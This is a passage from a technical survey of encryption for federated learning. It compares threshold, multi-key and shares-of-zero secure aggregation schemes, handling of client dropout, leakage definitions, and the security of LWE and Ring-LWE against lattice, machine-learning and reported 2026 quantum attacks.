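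*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a trusted key centre by using several servers that can decrypt only together. Each client splits its encrypted update among the servers and multiplies the update by an encrypted random number $r$, which the system generates jointly. The servers compute the statistics they need for screening and jointly decrypt the results, which are still multiplied by $r$. They can then sort and filter unencrypted numbers. Joint decryption is practical here because there are only a few servers, but it would be infeasible with many clients.

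The updates stay private unless all the servers collude. Kasyap and colleagues implemented the screening rules Krum, Trimmed Mean, FLTrust and MESAS. Their system was up to 100 times faster than Prio and up to 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also divide trust among servers. Clients can also check that the servers applied the screening rule correctly, as long as at least one server is honest.

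The random multiplier $r$ protects less than encryption does. The servers can compare clients only if the values are multiplied by the same $r$, which hides the values' sizes but not their ratios. If two decrypted results are 14 and 21, the servers know the originals were in the ratio 2 to 3, and a result of zero shows that the original was zero.

A client can instead attach a cryptographic proof that its update is no larger than an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about the update. Several systems do this, but Kasyap and colleagues consider size limits too simple a rule. An attacker can stay within the limit and still push the model in a harmful direction.

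Screening under encryption is therefore possible, but it slows computation and usually lets someone see more than the average update. This supports a weaker form of Zhang and colleagues' argument, that hiding updates from the server has drawbacks when clients may be malicious. The size of these drawbacks depends on the screening method and the number of clients, and no theorem establishes a minimum.

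### Efficiency as a third quantity

After accepting that clients with the key lose no utility, Zhang and colleagues moved the cost of encryption to efficiency. Their later theorem adds an efficiency reduction $\epsilon_e$, which is the extra communication or training cost caused by the protection:

$$\epsilon_p + \frac{C_d}{2}\,\epsilon_u + \frac{C_x}{2}\,\epsilon_e \ge C_1$$

This is the average of two separate inequalities. One is the earlier trade-off between leakage and utility, with its constant renamed $C_d$. The other is a trade-off between leakage and efficiency:

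$$\epsilon_p + C_x\,\epsilon_e \ge C_1$$

Zhang and colleagues note that Assumption 4.1 fails for Paillier encryption, so the three-way theorem doesn't apply to it. Only the trade-off between leakage and efficiency remains.

That trade-off relies on a new assumption, roughly that protected updates take more data to send than unprotected ones. This is usually true for encryption, but it already assumes most of the conclusion. The assumption also contains a slip. It requires a constant $\Xi$ to be positive but defines it as the smallest number that meets a certain condition, and that number is zero if every ciphertext is larger than every unencrypted update.

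The proof works if $\Xi$ is instead half the difference in size. In the earlier hospital example, BFV encryption increased each weight by 54 bits, from 32 to 86. The corrected theorem guarantees an increase of at least 27 bits, which is less informative than counting the bits directly. The compact secret-key scheme of Ball and colleagues shows that the extra communication can be close to zero, although encryption still takes some computing time. Zhang and colleagues don't give a lower bound for secret sharing because the assumption may not hold.

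They also suggest using their leakage bound to choose the size of a Paillier key. If $n$ is the large public number in the key and $m$ is the number of weights, the bound is

$$\epsilon_p \ge C_1 - \frac{1}{2}(e^{2\xi}-1)\left[1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{n^2}\right)^m\right]$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. The term in square brackets is practically 1 for a secure 2,048-bit $n$, but it is also practically 1 for a 100-bit $n$, which an ordinary computer can factor quickly. The bound can't tell a strong key from a worthless one because it measures how different ciphertexts look from weights and ignores how hard they are to decrypt.

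Later work has put more emphasis on measurement. *Optimizing Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2023) tries to minimise leakage, utility loss and training cost together. It searches for settings where reducing any one of them would increase another. It covers protections including differential privacy and BatchCrypt, an encryption system that packs many rounded gradient values into one ciphertext.

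*Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024) does the same for SecureBoost, a method for training decision trees across organisations. It estimates training time by multiplying the number of encryptions, decryptions and additions by the average time each takes. It measures leakage by the accuracy of an actual attack instead of the theoretical $\epsilon_p$. The result is easier to check but covers only that attack.

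*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) extends the original form of the argument beyond federated learning, proving a similar inequality for people who want to use a language model without revealing their prompts. The proof again combines a triangle inequality with a minimum utility loss of $\Delta/2$ times the total variation distance, so the result also depends on whose copy of the output one uses to measure utility.

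## The view that only the sum should be opened

If clients share a decryption key, any one of them can read the others' updates, and a server without a key can't use the model it helps to train. Secure aggregation avoids both problems because only the sum of the updates can be decrypted. If two clients' weights add up to 5, the server can work out the average, 2.5, but can't tell whether the clients sent 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

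In the simple LWE scheme described earlier, any key that decrypts a sum also decrypts each ciphertext in it. Designers can address this by splitting the key so that clients must cooperate to use it, or by giving every client a different key so that only the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the ciphertexts.

### Threshold encryption

In threshold encryption, each client holds an additive share of one decryption key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe a version for BFV and CKKS:

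1. Key shares. The clients agree on a random polynomial $a$. Client $i$ draws a secret $s_i$ and a small error $e_i$, and publishes $b_i = -a s_i + e_i$.
2. Public key. Adding up the $b_i$ gives $b = -a s + e$, where $s$ is the sum of the $s_i$ and $e$ the sum of the errors. The pair $(b, a)$ is an ordinary public key for $s$, although nobody knows $s$.
3. Encryption. Each client encrypts its update with this public key. The server adds the ciphertexts and gets $(c_0, c_1)$.
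4. Partial decryption. Client $i$ receives $c_1$ and returns $h_i = c_1 s_i$ plus some random noise.
5. Combination. Anyone who has $c_0$ and every $h_i$ can add them up. The result is $c_0 + c_1 s$ plus noise, which is what an ordinary decryption would calculate, and rounding or rescaling gives the sum of the updates.

The earlier two-client example shows why the shares work together. Its key was (3, 5) and its encrypted total was (17, 70) with 62, modulo 97. Suppose one client holds the share (40, 90) and the other holds (60, 12), which add up to (3, 5) modulo 97. The first client computes 17 × 40 + 70 × 90, which is 93 modulo 97. The second does the same with its share and gets 17. These results add up to 110, which is 13 modulo 97, the same number that the whole key gave. Subtracting 13 from 62 leaves 49, which rounds to a total weight of 5.

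The noise in step 4 is the smudging noise that made ciphertexts so large in the earlier 16-client example. It protects the shares. Without it, the number 93 would give an exact equation in the first client's two secret numbers, and one more such equation would reveal them.

If the server colludes with all clients but one, they still lack the last client's key share and can't decrypt that client's ciphertext. But once the sum is decrypted, they can subtract their own updates from it to get the remaining client's update, just as either client in a group of two can. Some papers therefore give the limit on colluding clients as all but one and others as all but two, but the protection is the same.

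A server that breaks the rules is more dangerous, because in step 4 it could send out the $c_1$ of one client's ciphertext and pretend that it belongs to the sum. The client's $c_1$ and the sum's $c_1$ both look random, so the clients would unknowingly help to decrypt that client's update. *Secure Linear Aggregation Using Decentralized Threshold Additive Homomorphic Encryption For Federated Learning* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes recording the ciphertexts on a blockchain, where a program automatically checks the server's additions. A server that cheats can lose money, and the clients can receive compensation. This discourages cheating but can't make a disclosed update secret again.

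### Multi-key encryption and xMK-CKKS

In multi-key encryption, each client encrypts with its own public key, and decrypting a sum takes the secret keys of everyone who contributed. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (Ma, Naas and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such scheme, MK-CKKS, fails when clients use it in the obvious way for federated learning.

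The trouble comes from the second half of each ciphertext. If client $i$ sends $(c_{0,i}, c_{1,i})$, only that client's key fits $c_{1,i}$, so the server can add up the first halves but has to keep the second halves separate. To help decrypt the sum, the client returns

$$\mu_i = c_{1,i}\, s_i + \text{noise}$$

But the server already has $c_{0,i}$, and $c_{0,i} + \mu_i$ is approximately the client's update. The clients therefore give the server every update when they follow the decryption procedure.

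Ma and colleagues' repair, xMK-CKKS, makes the second halves addable:

1. The clients add their public keys into one, and all of them encrypt with it.
2. The server adds both halves of the ciphertexts and publishes the total of the second halves, $C_1$.
3. Client $i$ returns $D_i = C_1 s_i$ plus noise.
4. The server adds all the $D_i$ to the total of the first halves and reads the sum of the updates.

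Each $D_i$ works only on the total, so it can't decrypt client $i$'s ciphertext. The algebra and the limits are now the same as in threshold encryption. The scheme protects an update if at least two clients don't collude, and every device has to take part in every decryption. The fix also loses an advantage of multi-key encryption, because adding a client changes the joint public key.

Ma and colleagues tested xMK-CKKS on ten small computers that trained a model to detect falls from motion sensor data. The model was 93.4% accurate, compared with 93.8% without encryption, and the devices drew 2.4 watts instead of 2.3. The model had only 492 weights, or about 4 kilobytes. Each device uploaded 87 kilobytes of ciphertext per round, then exchanged another 86 kilobytes for the joint decryption. Paillier ciphertexts for the same weights took 296 kilobytes.

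### Keys that open only their total

The other approach gives each client its own key $s_i$ and has all clients use the same public random matrix $A$. Client $i$ sends its scaled update $x_i$ as

$$c_i = A s_i + e_i + x_i$$

The server adds these up:

$$\sum_i c_i = A \sum_i s_i + \sum_i e_i + \sum_i x_i$$

If the server also receives $S = \sum_i s_i$, it can subtract $AS$ and round away the summed errors. This works because adding ciphertexts also adds their keys, a property called key homomorphism.

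Here is the two-client example again, with $q = 97$ and a scale of 10. Both clients use $a = (10, 20)$, but their keys differ:

| | Key | $\langle a, s_i \rangle$ mod 97 | Error | Weight | $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (3, 5) | 33 | 1 | 2 | 54 |
| Client 2 | (8, 4) | 63 | −2 | 3 | 91 |
| Sum | (11, 9) | 96 | −1 | 5 | 145, or 48 |

The server subtracts the summed key, 96, from 48 and gets −48, which is 49 modulo 97 and rounds to a total weight of 5. If it subtracts the same key from client 1's ciphertext, 54, it gets −42, which is 55 modulo 97. That would give a weight of 5.5, but client 1's real weight is 2.

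The summed key $S$ doesn't help the server decrypt an individual client's ciphertext, because the clients draw their keys uniformly at random. Client 1's key could still be anything, since some key for client 2 would bring the total to $S$. The server therefore still sees $c_1$ as an LWE ciphertext under an unknown key. Colluding clients can subtract their own keys from $S$, but if at least two clients are honest, this leaves only the sum of the honest clients' unknown keys.

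The server must receive $S$ without seeing the individual keys, which the clients can arrange using random shares of zero. Each client generates random lists that add up to zero, keeps one and privately sends one to each of the other clients. It then adds the list it kept to those it received to get $r_i$. The $r_i$ of all clients add up to zero, so each client can send $s_i + r_i$ to the server, which learns only the total. A key has a few thousand numbers while a model may have millions, so masking the keys requires far fewer random numbers than masking the updates in the same way.

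*Practical Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption for More Flexible and Efficient Secure Federated Average* (Pedrouzo-Ulloa, Boudguiga and colleagues) puts the shares of zero into the encryption. Client $i$ encrypts with the key $s_i + r_i$, where $r_i$ is its share of zero, and releases only a rounded $a s_i$ to decrypt the sum. That value doesn't decrypt the client's own ciphertext, because $a r_i$ still hides the update. When all the ciphertexts are added, the $a r_i$ terms cancel.

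This arrangement also prevents the ciphertext-swapping attack, because the clients compute $a s_i$ from a public polynomial that they generate themselves, and the server has nothing to substitute. However, the security proofs for these protocols cover only semi-honest parties.

### What the summed errors reveal

Once the server has rounded its result to get the total weight, it also knows the summed error, which is −1 in the example. This could be a problem, because the errors are what make LWE hard.

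Suppose two clients draw their errors from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, and the server learns that $e_1 + e_2 = z$. Its best guess for $e_1$ is then $z/2$. The actual value differs from this guess by a random amount $g$, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau/\sqrt{2}$ and is independent of $z$. The first ciphertext is therefore

$$c_1 = A s_1 + g + \frac{z}{2} + x_1$$

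Apart from the known shift $z/2$, this is an ordinary LWE ciphertext with errors about 30% smaller. If LWE is hard with errors of that size, the server still can't learn the client's key, error or update. LWE errors are whole numbers, which complicates the full proof. Ball and colleagues rely on a version of LWE called hint-LWE, in which the attacker also sees the error with other noise added to it. They extend the argument from two clients to many by replacing one ciphertext at a time.

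Repeated hints about the same error weaken the protection. After $r$ hints, each with fresh noise of the same size, the remaining uncertainty about the error has a standard deviation of $\tau/\sqrt{r+1}$. Ball and colleagues therefore set $\tau$ to $2 \times 3.2 \times \sqrt{r+1}$. For 1,000 published results, $\tau$ is about 200 instead of the usual 3.2, which makes $q$ only about six bits longer.

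### Secure stateful aggregation

Ball and colleagues needed many hints because their protocol keeps sums encrypted for later use. The server stores the encrypted sum from each round and can open only combinations of sums that the clients agree to. It may never see the plain sum from any one round.

Their purpose is to add noise more efficiently. If the server opens every round's sum with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the model after 1,024 rounds has a variance of $1{,}024\sigma^2$. Tree aggregation reuses and cancels earlier noise, so the variance grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, to the order of $100\sigma^2$. This requires the earlier noise to stay secret while later clients subtract it, but ordinary secure aggregation cannot store that noise between rounds.

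The clients are phones that take part in groups, called cohorts, and then leave, so the key must outlast each cohort. Each member of a cohort holds an additive share of one persistent key. The member splits this share into random pieces and sends them to randomly chosen members of the next cohort, who add up the pieces they receive. The new shares have the same total as the old ones, but they can't be used to decrypt an earlier client's ciphertext.

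With 1,000 clients per cohort and 1,000 rounds, a client uploads 449 kilobytes for 100,000 16-bit weights, which is 2.25 times the unencrypted size. For ten million weights, it uploads 35 megabytes, or 1.74 times the unencrypted size. These figures are low partly because each coefficient of a ciphertext can hold up to 16 weights. They exclude the much shorter messages between clients.

For a fixed group of institutions, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues compared their 2026 version of the shares-of-zero protocol with threshold encryption. In both cases 32 clients encrypted 16.4 million weights at about 20 bits of precision with BFV:

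| | Own keys with shares of zero | Threshold encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext per weight | 42 bits | 240 bits |
| Encryption, per client | 2.6 s | 6.5 s |
| Addition by the server | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Joint decryption, per client | 2.1 s | 28.8 s |

The first protocol sends only one of the two polynomials in each ciphertext and avoids the large smudging noise. At 42 bits per weight, an upload is only a third larger than unencrypted 32-bit weights and needs half the bandwidth of the shared-key hospital example. Protecting against colluding clients therefore doesn't have to use more bandwidth than a shared key does.

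### When clients drop out

If decryption needs every share and each of 32 clients has a 1% chance of disappearing during a round, 28% of rounds will fail.

Tian and colleagues let any $t$ clients decrypt. Each client distributes its key by Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number in a random curve. Any $t$ points determine the curve, and fewer reveal nothing about the number. But $t$ clients who collude with the server can now decrypt any update. With ten clients and $t = 7$, the system tolerates three absences and six colluders. Each extra absence it tolerates lowers the number of colluders it can tolerate by one.

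This is awkward with lattice encryption because recombining the shares magnifies their noise. Tian and colleagues say that one existing remedy, using a larger modulus, makes the polynomials longer, and that another, giving each client many simpler shares, takes too much communication. A third option, ElGamal encryption, avoids lattices but requires more computation. They propose a lattice construction that doesn't increase the modulus.

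*Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, splits the key among several servers instead. A client encrypts its update with the servers' public key and can then leave. Any $t$ of the $n$ servers can decrypt the sum, so decryption still works if $n - t$ of them fail. Updates stay private even if up to $t - 1$ servers and all but two clients are malicious, though a guaranteed correct result requires an honest majority of servers. Before decrypting, the servers check that the ciphertext is a sum of client ciphertexts. Mario ran 3.4 times as fast as ELSA, which uses two servers.

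With only one server, the shares-of-zero protocol can recover from a client dropping out by adding an extra round. According to Pedrouzo-Ulloa and colleagues, the remaining clients correct their ciphertexts to remove the missing client's update and decrypt with the keys that are left. The clients can also repeat the setup every round with whoever is available. In the tests of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the setup took 14 milliseconds of computing per client with 32 clients and 0.28 seconds with 512. However, every client sends a message to every other, or about 260,000 messages for 512 clients.

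Recovering a missing client's key is risky if its update has already arrived, because the server could then decrypt that update. Ball and colleagues prevent this with a second mask, a pseudorandom list that the client adds to its ciphertext. The client divides the seed for this list among a random committee from the next cohort, while another committee holds pieces of the client's key share. If the client finishes, the first committee releases the seed. If the client disappears, the second committee releases the key share and the seed stays secret. The server never gets both as long as neither committee has too many corrupt members.

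| Construction | Clients that may collude with the server | If a client drops out | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryption or xMK-CKKS, all shares needed | All but two | Decryption fails | Joint public key |
| Threshold encryption, any $t$ shares | $t - 1$ | Any $t$ clients can finish | Joint public key, and shares of each client's key |
| Key split among several servers | All but two, plus $t - 1$ servers | The others continue | Servers generate the key |
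| Own keys with shares of zero | All but two | An extra round repairs the sum | Private messages between all clients |
| Secure stateful aggregation | A fixed fraction of each cohort | Committees repair the sum | Directory of public keys for coming cohorts |

The fixed fraction in the last row depends on who chooses the cohorts. A malicious server could fill a cohort with fake clients and a single real one, then calculate the real client's update by subtracting its fake clients' updates from the sum. Ball and colleagues assume a semi-honest adversary and leave realistic defences against fake clients to future work.

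### Who should receive the average

Ma, Tian, Ball and their respective colleagues all give the server the result. This answers Zhang and colleagues' objection that the model is useless to a server without the key. But Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that the server usually doesn't need to see the result.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue partly from the history of secure aggregation, which researchers first developed for wireless sensors and smart meters. These devices send readings to a central collector and have no use for the total. The standard definition for that setting requires that the devices learn nothing about the total on their own. In federated learning, the clients need the average to continue training, while the server only has to coordinate them. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that a widely used definition of federated learning doesn't require the server to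 learn the intermediate results. Each average the server sees can reveal more about the training data, so they would give these averages only to the clients and let the server have the final model if the clients agree.

*ESAFL* (Wu, Zhang and Luo, 2023) had already called secure aggregation unsuitable for companies and hospitals, because such clients want nobody else to know the result. It also noted that joint decryption can reveal the result by accident. The partial decryptions are no longer encrypted, so anyone who intercepts them can finish the decryption, as could a server that relays them between clients.

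Clients can send their partial decryptions over private channels to one client, who computes the average and shares it with the rest. Wu and colleagues consider such channels burdensome to maintain over thousands of rounds. In their system, each client decrypts the sum in one step without the other clients' help, using keys that a trusted administrator hands out at the start or that the clients generate together.

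The average is much less secure than the individual updates. An individual update stays hidden even if the server colludes with all but two clients, but a single client can give the server the average. Hospitals bound by contracts may accept this risk, and they lose little by withholding the average from the server.

The argument is weaker when the clients are phones. Phones in the next round may be new to the system, and they need a readable model to start from. A party that stays for the whole of training has to supply it, and in Ball and colleagues' system that party is the server. Their clients add noise before encryption so that the model the server sees satisfies differential privacy. Using several servers doesn't by itself hide the sum from them either. Mario is formally meant to deliver the sum to the clients, but its servers decrypt it first.

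## Whether a server without the key learns nothing

Semantic security limits what a server without the key can work out about the data in a feasible amount of time, and it holds only as long as LWE or Ring-LWE stays hard. Zhang and colleagues take it to mean that a ciphertext gives the server no information about the data, so they put the leakage at exactly zero ($\epsilon_p = 0$), which is too strong.

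### What unlimited computing would reveal

Two quantities are statistically independent if learning one never changes the probabilities of the other, even with unlimited computation. A ciphertext and the data it encrypts are not independent. In the hospital example, $n$ is 2,048, $q$ has 43 bits, and the public key consists of $a$ and $p_0 = -as + e$, where the coefficients of $e$ are whole numbers from −19 to 19. A server with unlimited time could try all $3^{2048}$ (about $10^{977}$) possible keys, computing $p_0 + as'$ for each candidate $s'$ and checking whether all 2,048 coefficients fall in that range.

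The right key passes because the result is $e$. A wrong key gives coefficients that look random, each with about a 4 in a trillion chance of falling in that range. The probability that any wrong key passes is below $10^{-22{,}000}$. The public key therefore determines the decryption key, and the server could decrypt every update.

The server would then be in the same position as one with the key: leakage would be close to $C_1$, with almost no loss of utility. Theorem 4.6 derives its minimum utility loss from $\epsilon_p = 0$, so this minimum would practically disappear too.

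Zhang and colleagues write that what a semi-honest party can infer depends on the "statistical dependency" between the private data and the information exchanged. Encryption leaves nearly all of that dependency in place but makes it computationally infeasible to exploit.

A one-time pad leaks nothing to the server. Each client adds a fresh, uniformly random number modulo $q$ to every weight, the server sums the padded weights, and the clients subtract the total of the random numbers. The padded values have the same distribution whatever the weights are, so even a server with unlimited computing power learns nothing. However, Claude Shannon proved that such secrecy needs a key with at least as much randomness as the message. For a million 32-bit weights, each client needs 32 million random bits per round, and the clients must share them over a channel that is just as secure as the pad. By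 contrast, the hospitals' BFV key contains about 3,200 bits, and they reuse it in every round.

### Negligible leakage for efficient attackers

The correct claim is that no efficient server can answer a question about the data noticeably better with the ciphertexts than without them. In the one-bit example, a server that starts at 50/50 guesses correctly with a probability of at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is negligible. To put this on the scale of $\epsilon_p$, suppose someone knows only the server's guess. That person's beliefs are $\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha$, and for small $\alpha$ their distance from 50/50 is

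$$\epsilon_p \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A real server receives many ciphertexts. The usual proof replaces them one at a time with encryptions of zeros and adds up the changes in the server's chance of guessing correctly. If 100 hospitals send a million-weight model in each of 1,000 rounds, the server receives about 49 million ciphertexts. If each replacement changes that chance by at most $2^{-64}$, the total change is at most about 3 in a trillion.

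Zhang and colleagues define leakage by comparing full Bayesian beliefs, with no limit on the computing needed to reach them, and they present a bound on this leakage as a guarantee against any Bayesian inference attack. They do remark that an attack must run in polynomial time, which is the right restriction, but it would have to be part of the definition. With this restriction, their description fits any realistic server without the key, which can't use the model and learns a negligible amount, though not zero.

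Whether an attack runs in polynomial time is also a poor guide to the security of a system with fixed parameters. At $n = 2{,}048$, a polynomial attack that takes $n^{20}$ steps needs $2^{220}$ steps, while an exponential attack that takes $2^{n/50}$ steps needs only about $2^{41}$, which an ordinary computer can manage. Users need an estimate of how much computation an attack would take at the parameters they have chosen.

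### From lattice reduction to a security level

Most estimates of how hard LWE is to break start from lattice reduction. The attacker turns the noisy equations into a lattice that contains one unusually short vector, made up of the secret and the errors. The vectors that initially describe the lattice are long, so the attacker uses lattice reduction to find shorter ones.

The standard method, BKZ, works on blocks of $\beta$ vectors at a time. It finds a shortest vector within one block, moves on to the next, and repeats the process over the whole lattice. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take much longer. A common estimate is that the attack succeeds when

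$$\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma \le \rho^{\,2\beta - d}\,V^{1/d}, \qquad \rho \approx \left(\frac{\beta}{2\pi e}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, $d$ is the dimension of the lattice and $V$ measures how widely spaced its points are. The left side is the length of the part of the secret vector in the last block, and the right side is the length of the vector BKZ would otherwise find there. A larger $q$ spreads the lattice points out and increases $V$, so a smaller block is enough. This is why the tables of Bossuat and colleagues limit $q$.

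Within a block, an attacker usually uses sieving, which collects a huge list of lattice vectors and subtracts nearby pairs to get shorter ones. This takes roughly $2^{0.292\beta}$ operations. For $n = 2{,}048$ and a 53-bit $q$, the largest the tables allow at 128-bit security, the formula gives a block size of about 345. One sieve then takes about $2^{101}$ operations and stores about $2^{72}$ vectors. Repeated sieves and the computation needed for each operation account for the rest of the $2^{128}$. The hospitals' 43-bit $q$ requires a block size of about 460 and about $2^{135}$ operations per sieve.

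These figures depend on the best methods known. If someone reduced the constant 0.292 to 0.25, the 53-bit example would lose about 14 bits of security.

Two results from autumn 2026 improve the theory without changing such estimates. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can solve some versions of plain LWE in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If that factor were 1, the exponent at $n = 2{,}048$ would be about 1,000, far above 128.

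The other is an attack on Ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had ChatGPT derive it from methods in OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. For errors with 39 possible values and $n = 2{,}048$, the exponent in the attack's running time is over 4,000 if the hidden constant is 1, while trying every key takes only $2^{2{,}048}$ steps. The paper gives no key size at which the attack would beat lattice reduction.

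### Machine-learning attacks

An attacker can also use a neural network against LWE. In the method *TAPAS* (2025) describes, the attacker starts with a small set of noisy equations, generates millions more from it, and trains a model to predict $b$ from $a$. If the model does better than chance, it must have learned information about the secret, which the attacker extracts by querying the model with chosen inputs.

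*TAPAS*, a collection of data sets for this research, reports that such attacks match or beat conventional ones in certain settings with unusually simple keys. In 2024, Stevens and colleagues used their attack SALSA FRESCA to recover keys in dimension 1,024, but these were sparse binary keys, in which most entries are 0 and the rest are 1.

Sparse keys help the model because $\langle a, s \rangle$ is the sum of only a few entries of $a$. The sum wraps around $q$ only a few times, so some of the pattern survives. In the BFV and CKKS keys described earlier, about two-thirds of the entries are 1 or −1, or roughly 1,365 entries at $n = 2{,}048$, so the attack on sparse keys doesn't extend to them. But the attack gives clients a reason to avoid sparse keys, which some systems use for speed.

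### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

AI has affected lattice cryptography more by finding new mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. On 30 November, Anthropic released a collection of papers on lattices. The most prominent gives a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in two US standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

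Module-LWE works with a short list of $k$ secret polynomials instead of the single one in Ring-LWE. The number $k$ is called the rank, so Ring-LWE is the case $k = 1$. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time of the new algorithm as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the degree of the polynomials and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Leaving out constants, doubling $n$ from 2,048 to 4,096 raises the cost from $2^{121}$ to $2^{144}$. With $q$ held at about the same size, the same step takes security against earlier attacks from 128 bits to about 256.

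The new algorithm is much slower than the old attacks at the key sizes in the standards. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts and reports that Anthropic said the algorithm is faster only for very large keys. CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is unclear whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

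Anthropic said the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream system, structured or unstructured. Other findings in the collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers these findings meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers.

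Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, went further before the paper was out and wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes him as later adding that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part. This qualification gives little reassurance about Ring-LWE, because its rank is fixed.

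Doubts about structured lattices predate this algorithm. The hardness proof for Ring-LWE assumes that problems on ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank one, are hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that no expert would now rely on that assumption. A fast algorithm for ideal lattices would remove the proof's support for Ring-LWE but wouldn't by itself break it, because the proof only shows that Ring-LWE is at least as hard as the ideal-lattice problems. *Beyond LWE* (2026) similarly finds that the known quantum algorithms for ideal lattices matter for the foundations of Ring-LWE but not for its concrete security.

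In April 2024, a paper also claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for plain LWE, but two researchers independently found a bug that the author could not fix, according to the blog post *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024). *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a problem closely related to LWE, using a quasi-polynomial number of quantum states as input. The known way of turning LWE into that problem supplies only a polynomial number, so the result is not an attack on standard LWE.

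### Whether the algorithm threatens encrypted updates

CIRG lists "some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE" among the problems that the algorithm solves. It specifies power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which BFV and CKKS use when $x^n$ counts as −1 and $n$ is a power of two. Regev's survey had left open whether lattices with this symmetry are easier than general ones, and they now appear to be easier for a quantum computer when $n$ is large enough.

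Homomorphic encryption also scales in a way that favours the attacker, because the speed-up increases with the degree $n$. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing the rank. BFV and CKKS increase $n$ instead, usually to between 2,048 and 16,384, which is 8 to 64 times the degree in ML-KEM, and keep the rank at one.

Larger dimensions also don't make known attacks much harder in practice, because designers use them to allow a larger $q$. A system built for 128-bit security stays near 128 bits against lattice reduction at any $n$. The new algorithm would become the better attack once it needed fewer than about $2^{128}$ quantum operations, though the threshold would vary somewhat with the resources each operation takes.

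No published estimate shows how far away that point is. CIRG's figure covers only the two standards, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says only that the attack needs an extremely large degree. A crude extrapolation can start from the smallest version of ML-KEM, where $(\log_2 n)^2$ is 64 and the true exponent is above 1,000, so the hidden factor is at least 16. The same factor at $n = 16{,}384$ would give an exponent above 3,000.

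But the factor depends on the rank, which is 2 in that version of ML-KEM and 1 in Ring-LWE. If the exponent grew with the cube of the rank, 3,000 would shrink to about 380. Ryan notes that the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and the moduli in homomorphic encryption are far larger than ML-KEM's 12 bits. It is still an open question whether the dimensions used for encrypted updates come near the crossover.

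### Reducing the dependence on Ring-LWE

Aaronson expects designers to fall back on plain LWE, which people avoid because its keys are larger. This may be easier for federated averaging than for most uses of homomorphic encryption. In the secret-key scheme from the previous section, each client sends $A s_i + e_i + x_i$, and the matrix $A$ can be completely unstructured. Clients can generate $A$ from a short shared seed, so they don't need to send it, and the ciphertext is no larger than in a ring-based scheme.

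With $n = 2{,}048$ and a 43-bit $q$, encrypting a million weights takes about two billion multiplications and 11 gigabytes of pseudorandom numbers, which the client can generate and discard as it goes. That load is reasonable for a hospital's server but heavy for a phone.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A hybrid is simple to build for addition. A client splits each weight into two random numbers that add up to it, for example 5 into 60 and 42 modulo 97. It encrypts the first with BFV and the second with another additive scheme. The server adds the two sets of ciphertexts separately, and the clients decrypt both totals and add them together. An attacker has to break both schemes to read an individual weight.

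Plain LWE is the safer choice for the second scheme. Paillier has a different foundation, but a large quantum computer could break it with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but they said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

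### Ciphertexts that the server keeps

A server that can't read updates today can store them and wait for a better attack or a quantum computer. Ryan gives future quantum decryption as the reason organisations have been quicker to adopt new key-exchange methods than new signatures. The same reasoning applies to encrypted updates, and the server doesn't have to intercept anything because clients send it the ciphertexts.

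The server can store every encrypted update on one hard drive. At 10.8 megabytes per update, 100 hospitals training a million-weight model for 1,000 rounds produce about 1.1 terabytes. Medical records can stay sensitive for the rest of a patient's life. The clients can ask the server to delete old ciphertexts, but they can't check that it has.

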